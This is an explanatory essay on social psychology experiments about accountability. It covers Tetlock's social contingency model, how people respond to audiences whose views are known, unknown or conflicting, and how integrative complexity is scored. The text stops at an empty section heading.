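# Accountability to audiences with conflicting views, and how people cope with it

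## What does it mean to be accountable to an audience?

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's views or decisions to others whose judgement matters. Those others are the audience, which researchers in public administration call a forum. An audience can be one stranger, a board of directors or a whole electorate. Psychologists have run experiments on accountability for over fifty years, and the systematic review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 of them, from articles published between 1970 and 2016.

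The provincial government of British Columbia, for example, had to decide how to manage a sensitive area of old-growth forest. Some groups wanted to keep the economic benefits of logging, and others wanted the wilderness left alone. The government appointed a panel of scientists to develop the policy, and both the government and the panel would have to defend the same decision to both sides. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, report that the government and its scientists showed more complex reasoning than either the environmental activists or the timber companies' representatives. Roughly, this means they acknowledged more sides of the question and did more to connect them.

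The two audiences may explain this. Suedfeld and colleagues instead suggest that officials who care about both jobs and forests face a trade-off that a campaigner for one of them doesn't. Both explanations fit the case, and historical records alone can't easily separate them. An experiment could do so more easily, because the experimenter decides who must answer to whom.

### Justifying is more than being watched

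In the definition that Lerner and Tetlock (1999) gave the field in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, people are accountable when they expect, even implicitly, that somebody may call on them to justify what they believe, feel or do. Experimenters usually make this expectation explicit by promising volunteers a conversation in which they will have to justify themselves, then take the measurements before any conversation happens. The expectation affects people because they could be censured for conduct they can't acceptably explain.

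Several things resemble accountability but have different effects, most obviously having someone look at one's work. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, asked 82 students to write a short essay and then grade it themselves. All of them learned that a person called Chris Becker would receive the essay and the grades. Some expected to explain, justify and defend their grades to Becker in conversation, while the rest submitted theirs anonymously. Although both groups expected Becker to see their work, the students who had to justify their grades gave themselves an average of 7.71 on an 11-point scale, compared with 9.43 for the anonymous students.

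But these two groups differed in anonymity as well as in whether they had to give reasons, so the team tested the two factors separately in a further experiment with 150 students. Students who expected to justify their grades under their own names averaged 7.21. Those who expected to justify them in writing, but anonymously, averaged 7.94, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 averaged by students who were not accountable to anyone. For this task at least, having to give reasons had little effect unless someone could trace the reasons to the student who gave them.

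Only 28 of the 49 anonymous justifiers who answered a check question said that they would need to justify their grades, against 40 of 45 in the named group. So anonymity seems to have weakened the sense of being accountable too, although the differences in grades remained when Sedikides and colleagues adjusted for this statistically. An instruction to justify oneself matters only to the extent that the person believes it, which is why organisational researchers such as Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) concentrate on "felt accountability", meaning a person's own perception of having to answer.

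Self-consciousness is a closely related worry. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) told their accountable volunteers that they would tape the promised discussion. A tape recorder is a standard way of making people self-conscious, so the tape alone might have produced the results. They replied that every accountable group got the same warning about the tape, so it can't explain why the groups thought differently depending on who the audience was and whether they had already taken a stand.

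Accountability also differs from communicating a view. In older research by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, people expected to pass on their impressions to somebody who knew nothing about the subject. People who have to justify a view may face an audience that knows as much as they do, or more, and that can object. The two expectations can push judgement in opposite directions. For example, people tend to overestimate how much an essay reflects its writer's real convictions, and underrate the pressure on the writer to argue that side. This error grows when people expect to pass on their impressions and shrinks when they expect to justify them.

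A person can care a great deal about getting something right without having to answer to anyone for it. Raising the stakes of a judgement sometimes has similar effects to accountability, but Tetlock and colleagues point out that making a task more important has increased overconfidence, while accountability has reduced it.

### What experimenters vary

Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability isn't one variable and refers to "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". So it makes little sense to ask what accountability does in general. Experimenters change one of these elements and hold the rest as steady as they can.

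For this subject, the most important part of accountability is what people know about the audience's views. In the 1989 experiment, some volunteers were told that they would discuss four political issues with another student, but not what that student thought. Others were told that their partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. A comparison group was accountable to nobody. These volunteers used code numbers instead of names and were told that the data would go to researchers at another institution. A person can also face conflicting audiences, meaning two or more with known and incompatible demands. This is different from not knowing what one audience wants, as with the British Columbia officials, who had plenty of information about what people wanted from them.

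Accountability also varies in timing, in two ways. One is when people learn that they will have to justify themselves. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) had people read test-takers' answers to a personality questionnaire and then predict how the test-takers would behave. Some learned that they were accountable before reading the answers and some only afterwards, and only the early notice changed how they judged. This suggests that accountability works partly by changing how people take in evidence, which is hard to redo once they have formed an impression. The other is whether people have already committed themselves to a position. In the 1989 experiment, all the accountable volunteers knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions, but some wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale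 and others did so afterwards.

People can be accountable for how they made a decision or for how it turned out, a distinction Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) draw in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Under pure process accountability, a doctor has to show that the treatment followed good practice, whether or not the patient recovered, while under pure outcome accountability only the recovery counts. Most institutions mix the two. Advocates of process accountability say it's unfair and wasteful to punish people for bad luck. Advocates of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for procedure will follow it as a ritual and then use it as an excuse.

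Laboratory experiments tend to confound the distinction between process and outcome accountability with how much people know about the audience. Patil and colleagues point out that volunteers who must justify their process usually don't know which procedures the evaluator considers good, while those who answer for outcomes often do know the standard, such as agreement with a statistical model or an expert. So when process accountability produces better results, part of the reason may be that people didn't know what their audience wanted. In an organisation where everybody knows the approved procedure, people could satisfy a demand for good process simply by conforming.

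Smaller details of an experiment matter as well. Asking people to explain their conclusions sounds polite, but requiring it sounds threatening. Volunteers may also respond differently to a curious listener than to a hostile one, or to a fellow student than to someone of higher status. Patil and colleagues note that a word or two in the instructions can shift these impressions, and that nobody has fully worked out how the impressions affect people. This is a reason to be careful about comparing two experiments just because both are described with the word "accountable".

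### The intuitive politician

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, set out the theory behind much of this work in the mid-1980s. Most research on judgement at the time studied how people processed information when they worked on a problem alone and answered to nobody. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, objected that this research had virtually ignored the social and organisational settings in which people make decisions. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to explain their decisions to a boss, a client or a colleague.

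Tetlock framed the objection with an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, that a research programme rests on a hard core of assumptions its members don't test. He thought the hard core of cognitive research on judgement was mentalism (explaining choices by what goes on in the mind) and individualism (studying one mind at a time). His alternative was to picture the decision maker as an intuitive politician, because ordinary people, like politicians, have constituencies to keep happy. This picture has its own hard core, which is that having to account for one's conduct is a universal problem of social life, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to.

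Tetlock offered the view of people as politicians as a complement to the cognitive research programme, and thought each was valid in some circumstances. Still, which view we take affects what looks like a mistake. Someone who adopts the boss's opinion without examining it is judging the evidence poorly, but that makes sense for a politician because it secures approval with almost no effort.

### The social contingency model

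Tetlock's social contingency model also assumes that people are "cognitive misers" who prefer rules of thumb that let them make up their minds quickly, easily and with confidence. He borrowed this assumption from the cognitive research he was criticising. If it is right, how people respond to accountability should depend on whether they have an easy way to keep the audience's approval.

Suppose a student must justify her opinion on capital punishment to a stranger. If she knows the stranger opposes it and she hasn't yet taken a stand, she can easily oppose it too, without weighing the arguments. Tetlock uses the term "acceptability heuristic" for adopting the position that the audience is known to favour. This needn't be cynical or even conscious. Tetlock told Beck that people sometimes shift toward the prevailing view without noticing, and at other times shift deliberately and return to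 their earlier position once the audience has gone.

Now suppose she knows nothing about the stranger's views. She can't conform to an opinion she can't identify, and anything she says might meet an objection. The safest preparation is to work out what a critic from either side could say and settle on a position she can defend against it. This is preemptive self-criticism, the only branch of the model in which having to answer to somebody makes people think harder about both sides. The political scientist Alexander George had recommended something similar for governments, with advisers from different parts of an organisation holding structured debates while leaders kept their own views to themselves. Tetlock singled it out as especially worth investigating.

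In the last case, she has already declared her position. Conforming would now mean visibly backing down, and self-criticism would give her opponent arguments to use against her. People don't want to look afraid to stand by their views, so she is likely to put most of her effort into finding reasons why she was right all along, which is called defensive bolstering.

| Position already taken? | Audience's views | Predicted response | What the person does |
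|---|---|---|---|
| No | Known | Acceptability heuristic | Moves toward the audience's position |
| No | Unknown | Preemptive self-criticism | Anticipates objections and weighs several sides |
| Yes | Known or unknown | Defensive bolstering | Looks for reasons why the position is right |

The model appealed partly because it reconciled findings that had seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to answer to tough-minded constituents made fewer concessions, which looks like conformity. In other studies, people who had to justify their judgements paid more attention to evidence against their first impressions. In an experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put more resources into a policy that was already failing. In Tetlock's account, all these people were acting sensibly given what they knew about their audiences and what they had already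 committed themselves to. The 1989 experiment directly tested all three predictions, and its results broadly supported them.

The model leaves open whether conforming is as thoughtless as the word "heuristic" implies. A student preparing to meet a liberal partner might imagine how a liberal sees the issue and shift toward that view because some of the arguments seem persuasive. Tetlock and colleagues saw that timing could help distinguish the two explanations. If conformity is automatic, people should shift just as much whether or not they've had time to think first, but if it comes from taking the other person's perspective, they should shift more after writing down their thoughts.

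A similar doubt applies to unknown audiences. Someone who has no idea what the listener thinks could simply mark the middle of the scale, assuming that nobody will be very far from it. That takes no effort, yet on an opinion scale it looks identical to a moderate view reached by hard thinking. The model also allows for mixtures of strategies, such as guessing the audience's position, moving toward it and anticipating objections. Such mixtures are surely realistic, but they make the model harder to refute from people's stated opinions alone, since almost any opinion is compatible with some mixture.

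The original model also did not cover audiences with conflicting views. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) later extended the research to such audiences and added the possibility that people avoid the decision altogether.

### Scoring how people think

Researchers have to look at the reasoning as well as the conclusion to tell a lazy middle position from a considered one. They usually do this by measuring integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 that trained readers assign to a text. The score depends on differentiation and integration. Differentiation is recognising that an issue has more than one side or dimension. Integration is drawing connections between those sides, for example by spelling out a trade-off, so it requires differentiation.

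Tetlock and colleagues give examples from what their volunteers wrote about capital punishment. One volunteer, whose answer scored 1, called the practice barbaric, said that civilised societies don't kill to avenge crimes, however evil, and claimed not to understand why some people find the issue difficult. Another, whose answer scored 3, put two considerations side by side, thinking that some crimes were disgusting enough to deserve death but worrying that imperfect courts would execute an innocent person. A third, whose answer scored 5, could see why people disagree, since the question looks different to victims and to criminals, and thought that leniency was sometimes justified. This person favoured the death penalty, but only for especially vicious crimes and only where guilt was beyond doubt.

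The answer scoring 5 takes a side, unlike the answer scoring 3, so an answer can be complex without being neutral. The writer earns the higher score by using the competing considerations to work out when the penalty should apply.

In *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (Baker-Brown and colleagues, 1992), a score of 7 requires an overarching principle that explains how the different considerations interact. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 mark transitions where the next level is implicit but not spelled out. None of the 1989 volunteers reached 7, and the average in every group fell between about 1.3 and 2.1. A rise in complexity in that experiment therefore mostly means that more people acknowledged a second side, not that they produced intricate syntheses.

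The score measures the structure of an argument, not whether the argument is correct. One could easily write an argument for the death penalty that scores 1 and an argument against it that scores 5. Suedfeld and colleagues describe research on American politics before the Civil War, in which moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union scored higher than both radical abolitionists and supporters of slavery. Few readers today would conclude that the abolitionists had a worse position than the moderates.

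Counting words can't replace a human scorer. A phrase like "on the other hand" may suggest a score of 3, and "absolutely" a score of 1, but neither determines the score. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, describe training workshops of up to two weeks, after which a new scorer should reach 85 per cent agreement, or a correlation of .85, with an expert. The two scorers in the 1989 experiment reached .87. Only one of them did not know the hypotheses or which group each text came from, and that scorer's score was used whenever the two disagreed. Scores also depend on factors unrelated to the audience. Time pressure and fatigue probably lower them, and written material tends to score higher than speech, so only texts produced under similar conditions can be compared fairly.

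People might also write in a complex way just for show. The 1989 experimenters reduced this risk by telling volunteers that their written thoughts were confidential and that the discussion partner would see only their marks on the opinion scales. This removed the most obvious reason to write for the partner's benefit, though it didn't guarantee candour.

They backed up the complexity score with a cruder measure, the ratio balance index. It divides the number of liberal or conservative thoughts a person listed on an issue, whichever is larger, by the total number listed, so four liberal thoughts and one conservative one give 0.8. A value of 1 means all the thoughts were on the same side. The index had a strong negative correlation with complexity, averaging −.80.

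Even with careful scoring, the content of people's thoughts can affect a measure of how those thoughts are structured. In the same data, people who listed more conservative thoughts tended to score higher on complexity (a correlation of .34), while the number of liberal thoughts was almost unrelated to complexity (.07). Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the makeup of the group. The volunteers produced 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, so a conservative thought often qualified an otherwise liberal argument, and qualifications raise the score. The pattern would probably reverse in a mostly conservative group.

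## What do people do when they know, or cannot know, what their audience thinks?

People often shift their opinions before anyone has argued with them. In 1973, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues told volunteers that they would soon discuss an issue with a peer who held the opposite view, then asked for their opinions beforehand. Volunteers who expected an immediate conversation moved toward the middle of the scale, and so toward their partner's view. When the experimenters called off the discussion, opinions returned to about where they had started. Tetlock calls such movements "elastic-band shifts" in his interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*.

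The evidence is mixed on whether people with a known audience just say what the audience wants to hear. Opinions that shift and then return like this suggest that they do, but the early experiments were small, and a later, larger one found that people's private thoughts shifted too.

### How elastic are the shifts?

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments in which volunteers learned that somebody was about to challenge their opinion. Most expected to hear or read a persuasive message and only a few expected a conversation, so this work is related to accountability research but separate from it. Across 20 studies, warned people moved toward the coming message before receiving it, by 0.37 standard deviations relative to unwarned people (d = 0.37). In seven studies where the experimenter announced the message and then cancelled it, the shift was 0.08, which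 is indistinguishable from zero.

Six of the studies measured opinions with and without a cancellation. In all six, the shift toward the message was weaker after the cancellation, but it didn't always disappear. In two experiments by Hass and Mann, who warned people of a highly persuasive message from an expert, the shift fell from 1.01 to 0.49 and from 1.16 to 0.57, so about half remained. The groups were so small that neither remaining shift is reliably different from zero. Still, these two experiments had the largest shifts without a cancellation, and they don't fit well with the idea that opinions always return completely to where they started.

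Cialdini's own results look weaker alongside these other studies than their reputation suggests. For the 1973 experiment, Wood and Quinn calculate an average shift of 0.19, comparing 34 warned people with 35 others, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.66. They calculated it conservatively, so the true figure may be higher. The average is low partly because it combines people who expected to state their views to the partner with people who expected to record them privately. When Wood and Quinn separated the two groups and added a similar 1968 experiment by Kay Deaux, those expecting a discussion had shifted by 0.87 and those expecting privacy by 0.29. The difference is large but, with so few people, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

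How people respond also depends on how much they care about the topic. In 1976 Cialdini's group asked female high school students about waiting a year after school before marrying, and sorted them by how important the question was to them personally. Students who didn't much care moved toward the expected partner's view (0.29), while those who did care moved away from it (−0.31), so the overall average was close to zero. In a second experiment, university students heard about a new policy that would begin either immediately or years later. They moved toward the partner's view if the policy was distant (0.35) and away from it if it was immediate (−0.23). Each of these four figures compares groups of 20 or fewer, so none is reliable alone, but together with a third study they show reliably more resistance on topics that people have a stake in. Having a stake seems to work a little like having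 already declared a position.

Cialdini thought people were moving to a middle position that looks flexible and that they could defend to anybody. An older explanation, by McGuire and Millman, is that people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible when their opponent persuades them. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the opponent in these experiments is nearly always on the other side of the midpoint, so moving toward the middle also means moving toward the opponent. Wood and Quinn looked for studies where people knew the topic but not the opponent's position. Someone who wants to look moderate can still move to the middle, but someone who wants to agree doesn't know which position to move toward. Three such studies gave an average shift of 0.11, and Wood and Quinn concluded that the usual shifts reflect agreement.

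This is weak evidence for their conclusion. The three studies had 10, 12 and 55 people in their warned groups, and the margin of error on the average runs up to 0.46, so a moderation effect as large as the 0.37 found in the main analysis could easily have gone undetected. Wood and Quinn also accept that concern for appearances probably explains the shifts before an actual discussion on a topic people don't care much about, which is the situation closest to accountability.

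Knowing what the other side thinks had little effect on people's opinions unless they expected to face the opposing message. Two of the studies included people who heard about the message but did not expect to receive it, and their opinions didn't change significantly, even when the experimenters described the source as an expert. So the opinion changes don't seem to be explained by people sensibly treating disagreement as evidence that they might be wrong.

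### Adding the audience nobody can read

Cialdini measured how people's opinions shifted, but not how they reasoned. Tetlock also measured reasoning in an experiment published in 1983, in which people expected to justify their views to someone liberal, someone conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Tetlock's summary two years later was that people who knew their audience's views shifted their stated positions toward them and thought no more complexly than usual, while people who didn't know them kept their positions and thought more complexly.

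In the same experiment, people who resisted shifting their views toward those of a known audience wrote more complex thoughts than those who shifted. This may be because people who plan to disagree have to prepare for objections that people who plan to agree can ignore.

The 1983 experiment is weak evidence about attitudes, though. The comparisons Wood and Quinn could use had only 12 people in each group. For people who knew just the topic, they calculate a shift of −0.06, which agrees with Tetlock's report that an unknown audience did not change people's positions. For people who wrote down their thoughts first, they calculate −0.41, a shift away from the other side, but the margin of error runs from −1.22 to 0.40, and the type of warning varied within the comparison. These results can't confirm or rule out a shift toward known audiences. Testing for one required a bigger experiment that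 also varied whether people had already committed themselves.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 volunteers to eight groups of about 40, one for each combination of audience (none, one with unknown views, liberal or conservative) and order (thoughts or ratings first). The volunteers considered four policies that were controversial at the time: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, capital punishment, and a "nuclear freeze" under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. The liberal audience favoured affirmative action and the freeze and opposed tuition and the death penalty, and the conservative audience took the opposite side on all four.

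Volunteers had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings about each issue. The experimenters averaged ratings on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good). Accountable volunteers knew that the conversation would focus on these ratings.

| Order | Accountable to | Complexity (1–7) | Balance index (1 = one-sided) | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Attitude (7 = most liberal) |
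|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | Nobody | 1.56 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 5.49 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 4.37 |
| Attitudes first | Nobody | 1.64 | 0.86 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 4.64 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
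| Attitudes first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 4.71 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 4.67 |

Among people who listed their thoughts before taking a position, those with a liberal partner reported attitudes 0.69 points more liberal than people who answered to nobody, and those with a conservative partner reported attitudes 0.43 points more conservative. Both differences are statistically significant. The shift toward the liberal partner is hard to describe as moderation, because the average rose from 4.80 to 5.49, further from the scale's midpoint of 4. Moderation is still possible, since conservative volunteers who moved to the middle would also have raised the average. The shift toward the conservative partner could reflect either moderation or movement toward the partner's views.

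The average for people with an unknown partner barely moved, from 4.80 to 4.68. There is little sign that they simply marked the middle of the scale. If everybody had gone halfway to the midpoint, the average would have dropped to 4.40, so there was no general shift of that size, although an average this close to the middle isn't a sensitive test. However, a review by Johnson and Eagly, which Wood and Quinn describe, concluded from five other studies that people moderate their views when they expect to state them to others whose positions they don't know, so lazy moderation probably does happen sometimes.

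The complexity scores are the better evidence that the volunteers were doing something more demanding. Having a partner whose views were unknown raised average complexity from 1.56 to 2.05 on a seven-point scale, significantly higher than in any other group, including the two whose partners' views were known. This half-point rise is larger than it sounds. If every answer had scored either 1 or 3, the share of answers with more than one side would have risen from 28 per cent to a little over half. The real scores were more varied, but the simplification gives a fair idea of the size.

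The increase was significant for three of the four issues. There was also an increase for the fourth, tuition, but it wasn't significant. This may be because tuition was the only issue that would have meant a large new bill for students at the university, and the research on warnings suggests that people with a personal stake mostly defend themselves. This is a guess, because nobody measured how much each issue mattered to the volunteers.

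This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, but a similar comparison in an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (Ploger, 2018), did not reproduce it. In the thesis, 185 students gave their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Half were promised complete anonymity, and half expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know. Complexity did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .324). The accountable students also didn't acknowledge opposing views any more often, relative to how often they added points for one view.

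They did, however, drop out of the study at a significantly higher rate (p = .007). This makes the null result hard to interpret, because the students who stayed were no longer a random half. If the students who felt torn about the issues left, their absence could have hidden a real increase in complexity, but the dropout could also have biased the comparison in the other direction. In 1989, accountable volunteers rated themselves more nervous than unaccountable volunteers did (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and more uncomfortable with the experiment (4.26 against 3.15), but they also liked it more and had more fun. Ploger's students may have felt more of the discomfort and less of the fun, which could explain the dropout.

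### After taking a stand

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had rated the policies before listing their thoughts, making their thinking less complex. Complexity scores averaged 1.64 for those who answered to nobody, 1.39 for those with an unknown partner, 1.32 with a liberal one and 1.47 with a conservative one. Among people who hadn't yet committed themselves, the unknown partner had prompted the most complex thinking. The commitment here was only a few marks made on a rating scale minutes earlier, and real decision makers have usually committed themselves far more heavily.

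The evidence is weaker for the conservative partner than for the other two audiences. Tetlock and colleagues report p = .05 for that partner, but their test statistic corresponds to about .10 on an ordinary two-sided test. The drop for the unknown and liberal partners doesn't depend on the choice of test. The balance index shows the same pattern more weakly. Thoughts became somewhat more one-sided under accountability, but the difference was significant only for people with a liberal partner (0.92 against 0.86).

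Fatigue from writing later in the session wouldn't by itself explain these volunteers' simpler thoughts, because the people who answered to nobody showed no drop. Volunteers who rated first also produced thoughts that more closely matched the attitudes they were about to defend, as we would expect from defensive bolstering. The correlation between their attitudes and the number of liberal thoughts was .74, compared with .60 among those who wrote first. For conservative thoughts it was −.76, compared with −.58.

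Research on warnings shows a similar defence in people who have not declared a view. Wood and Quinn found that once the challenge came, people who had been warned of it were less persuaded than people who had not, with an effect size of 0.38 across 17 studies. Distracting the warned people between the warning and the message removed this difference, apparently because they needed the time to prepare their case.

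### What did not fit the model

The volunteers who rated the policies straight away didn't conform, even though they knew who their partner was and that the partner would see their ratings. Their average rating was 4.71 with a liberal partner and 4.67 with a conservative one, compared with 4.64 with no accountability. If conformity were as automatic as the word "heuristic" implies, they should have conformed at least as much as the volunteers who thought first.

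Tetlock and colleagues concluded that people had shifted by taking the partner's perspective, and the thoughts people listed are consistent with this. People expecting a liberal partner listed fewer conservative thoughts than people who answered to nobody (0.49 against 0.78) and slightly more liberal ones. People expecting a conservative partner listed more conservative thoughts and fewer liberal ones. Because the volunteers leaned liberal, imagining a conservative's view made their thoughts about as mixed as those of people with an unknown partner.

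Wood and Quinn's review conflicts with the 1989 experiment, in which the shift appeared only when people had thought first. In two studies, experimenters distracted people between the warning and the opinion question, and these people still moved toward the coming message (0.60). In four studies, people listed their thoughts first, and on average they didn't move (−0.02). So in the research on warnings, early agreement seems to need almost no thought, and thinking seems to remove it.

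Some of this conflict may come from averaging. One of the four thought-listing studies found a shift of 1.17 toward the message, while the other three found shifts between −0.03 and −0.41, so the average of −0.02 doesn't describe a typical result well. The tasks also differ. A person who wants to avoid looking gullible can move an opinion toward an expert's without understanding the expert's reasons, whereas a person who must justify an opinion to a liberal needs reasons that a liberal might accept, and finding them takes some work. Both findings could therefore be true, each for its own kind of task, but nobody has shown this. The safest conclusion is that people move toward the views of known audiences, but that "heuristic" is a questionable name for how they do it.

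People's thinking became simpler only when they had taken a position and had to defend it to somebody. The model had also predicted that taking a position would simplify their thinking even if they never had to defend it, because people like to feel consistent. But volunteers who answered to nobody scored 1.64 when they wrote after rating the policies and 1.56 when they wrote before. Those who wrote afterwards listed more liberal thoughts, 2.26 against 1.75, so commitment may have encouraged them to add reasons on the prevailing side, but they acknowledged other sides about as much as those who wrote first.

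This result has two plausible explanations. One is that people who expect to meet a critic notice more inconsistencies in their own views and resolve them for their own peace of mind. The other is that they are rehearsing for an argument, and the opponent's best points wouldn't help them win it. Tetlock and colleagues thought both were probably true and didn't try to choose between them.

Personality explained little. Volunteers who scored high on dogmatism, a measure of rigid, either-or thinking, wrote somewhat less complex thoughts overall (a correlation of −.21). But they didn't bolster their positions more than others did, or criticise themselves less when facing an unknown partner. Social anxiety didn't predict who conformed (all correlations were below .10), though it should have if people conform because they want approval.

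Tetlock and colleagues report that anxious people wrote more complex thoughts before meeting an unknown partner, and less complex ones when they had already taken a stand and expected a conservative partner. This is only weak evidence that anxiety amplifies whichever response a situation prompts. The paper prints both correlations with a minus sign (−.38 and −.46) but describes opposite effects, so there is presumably a misprint. Each correlation also comes from only about 40 people and was one of many that the team checked.

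### Do people change their minds or only their statements?

One of the four main questions in Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review is whether accountability changes what people think or only what they say. The answer matters in practice. If accountability changes only what people say, a manager who has made her preferences known will hear agreement from staff who privately think she's wrong. If it changes what they think, her staff may not disagree with her even in private.

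The evidence suggests that volunteers who did not know their partner's views changed how they thought, because the extra complexity appeared in confidential notes that the partner would not see. They might still have wanted to impress the experimenter, but volunteers who knew their partner's views wrote for the same experimenter, and their thoughts were less complex.

For known audiences, Tetlock and colleagues tried to separate performance from a change of mind statistically. They measured how much of the attitude shift remained among people who had listed similar numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts. Adjusting for these private thoughts should have made little difference if the shifts were pure performance, and should have removed them if they were entirely a change of mind. The shifts shrank substantially but remained statistically significant. After the same adjustment, the effect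 of the audience no longer depended reliably on whether people had listed their thoughts before or after rating their attitudes.

The shifts were probably part sincere and part for show, but the analysis can't establish how large each part was. Counting thoughts is a crude way to measure what somebody believes, because a strong argument counts the same as a weak one. Any sincere change that the count misses will be left over after the adjustment and look like insincerity. The analysis could also overstate sincerity, because people who had already decided to agree with their partner might then have gathered supporting thoughts to feel comfortable with the decision.

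The elastic shifts could be sincere, although they seem to point toward performance because they disappear along with the audience. Wood and Quinn argue along these lines that cancelling the message should not have erased the change if people had been trying to reach an accurate view. But a student who expects a liberal partner might spend five minutes recalling the best reasons for affirmative action, and she may honestly feel more favourable while those reasons are fresh. If the experimenter then cancels the meeting, she stops thinking about them and returns to her usual view.

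The available experiments can't distinguish this student from one who was flattering her partner all along. The 1989 researchers measured private thoughts but didn't cancel the conversation and ask for opinions again. Researchers in the cancellation studies did ask again, but mostly without a record of what people had been thinking. An experiment that combined both methods and collected anonymous opinions a week later would be much more informative than either.

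### Whose audience?

The 1989 volunteers were mostly liberal. They moved further toward the liberal partner than toward the conservative one, even though an average of 4.80 on a seven-point scale left them much more room to move in the conservative direction. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the liberal atmosphere around them made them reluctant to shift to the right. So volunteers expecting a conservative partner may also have been thinking of everyone else they knew as a second audience.

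The same atmosphere may also explain how volunteers reasoned when they disagreed with their partner. Among those expecting a liberal, the more conservative volunteers wrote more complex and more mixed thoughts than the liberal ones, as in 1983. Among those expecting a conservative, the liberal volunteers showed no such extra effort. Tetlock and colleagues think the campus's liberal majority explains this more simply than a difference between liberals and conservatives would. A conservative there was outnumbered and had reason to expect objections from all sides, while a liberal facing one conservative still had the majority's support. Repeating the experiment at a mostly conservative university would test this directly.

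The partner in the 1989 experiment was also always a peer and a stranger with no power over the volunteer, which is about as mild an audience as there is. People may defer far more to a boss or a regulator. In the research on warnings, people shifted by 0.71 on average toward experts and not at all toward peers (−0.04). That comparison exaggerates the effect of status, because people in the studies with experts also tended to be promised more persuasive messages and asked factual questions.

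Each volunteer also had only one partner to satisfy, and the partners whose views were known were either liberal on all four issues or conservative on all four. No one had to justify the same opinion to both a liberal and a conservative. Someone who did would know exactly what each partner wanted, so ignorance of their views couldn't be what prompted careful thought, and any move toward one partner's view would be a move away from the other's.

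## What do people do when their audiences want opposite things?

A town councillor might have to explain her view of free trade both to local exporters, who want more of it, and to factory workers, who want less. She knows what both groups think, so she could still conform by adopting the exporters' position without weighing the arguments, as someone with one known audience might. But that would anger the workers.

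Someone who has to justify herself to two audiences who disagree knows before she speaks that a plain yes or a plain no will displease somebody. If she faced a single stranger whose views she didn't know, she might happen to say what the stranger already thought, and a moderate answer would probably not be very far off.

She would also have to prepare differently. The stranger will probably object from only one side, so she can prepare a separate reply for each side. The exporters and the workers will both object to the same answer, so she needs one position she can defend to both, such as supporting free trade if the firms that gain from it pay to retrain the people who lose their jobs. Separate replies require only differentiation, while a joint position requires integration. If this reasoning is right, conflicting audiences should lead people to think in ways that score higher on the complexity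 scale than an unknown audience does.

### The free trade experiment

Green and colleagues studied conflicting audiences directly, also using free trade as the issue. Some volunteers read strong arguments both for and against it, while others read strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. Some then expected their views to stay anonymous, others expected to justify them to a pro-trade audience, and the rest expected to justify them to both a pro-trade and an anti-trade audience.

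Green and colleagues distinguish interpersonal conflict, which is being caught between people who disagree, from intrapsychic conflict, which is being torn between arguments. Varying the strength of the arguments helps to separate the two. Someone who has read a strong case for free trade and a weak one against it can easily make up her own mind, even if she then has to face people who disagree with each other. If both cases are strong, she may be torn even if nobody will ever ask what she thinks. Volunteers reasoned most complexly when they faced both kinds of conflict, having read strong arguments from each side and expecting to answer to both audiences.

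Volunteers who expected both audiences and had read strong arguments on both sides reasoned more complexly than anonymous volunteers who had read the same arguments. They also reasoned more complexly than people who expected both audiences but had read a weak case on one side. Strong arguments on both sides may give people more material for a complex answer, but neither the arguments nor the conflicting audiences can fully explain why the first group reasoned more complexly.

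The peak doesn't show whether conflicting audiences and good arguments on both sides strengthen each other's effects or just add up. If conflicting audiences make people think harder only when both sides have good arguments, a manager who invites two hostile departments to a meeting without briefing anyone properly will gain nothing. If the effects add up, there will still be some benefit.

Comparing the conflicting audiences to the single one has a further problem. The single audience always favoured free trade, so volunteers who agreed had nobody to argue with, while volunteers with two audiences had at least one opponent if they took a side. In Tetlock's 1983 experiment, people who resisted their audience's view wrote more complex thoughts than people who went along with it, so some of the extra complexity in the two-audience group may come from expecting any opponent. Adding a group of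 free trade supporters who faced only an anti-trade audience would help settle this.

The experiment also had no audience with unknown views, so it can't show whether conflicting audiences produce more integration than an audience whose views are unknown. The 1989 experiment included an audience with unknown views but no conflicting audiences. It also used different issues and instructions, which might explain any difference in scores between the two experiments.

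### Two audiences or two demands?

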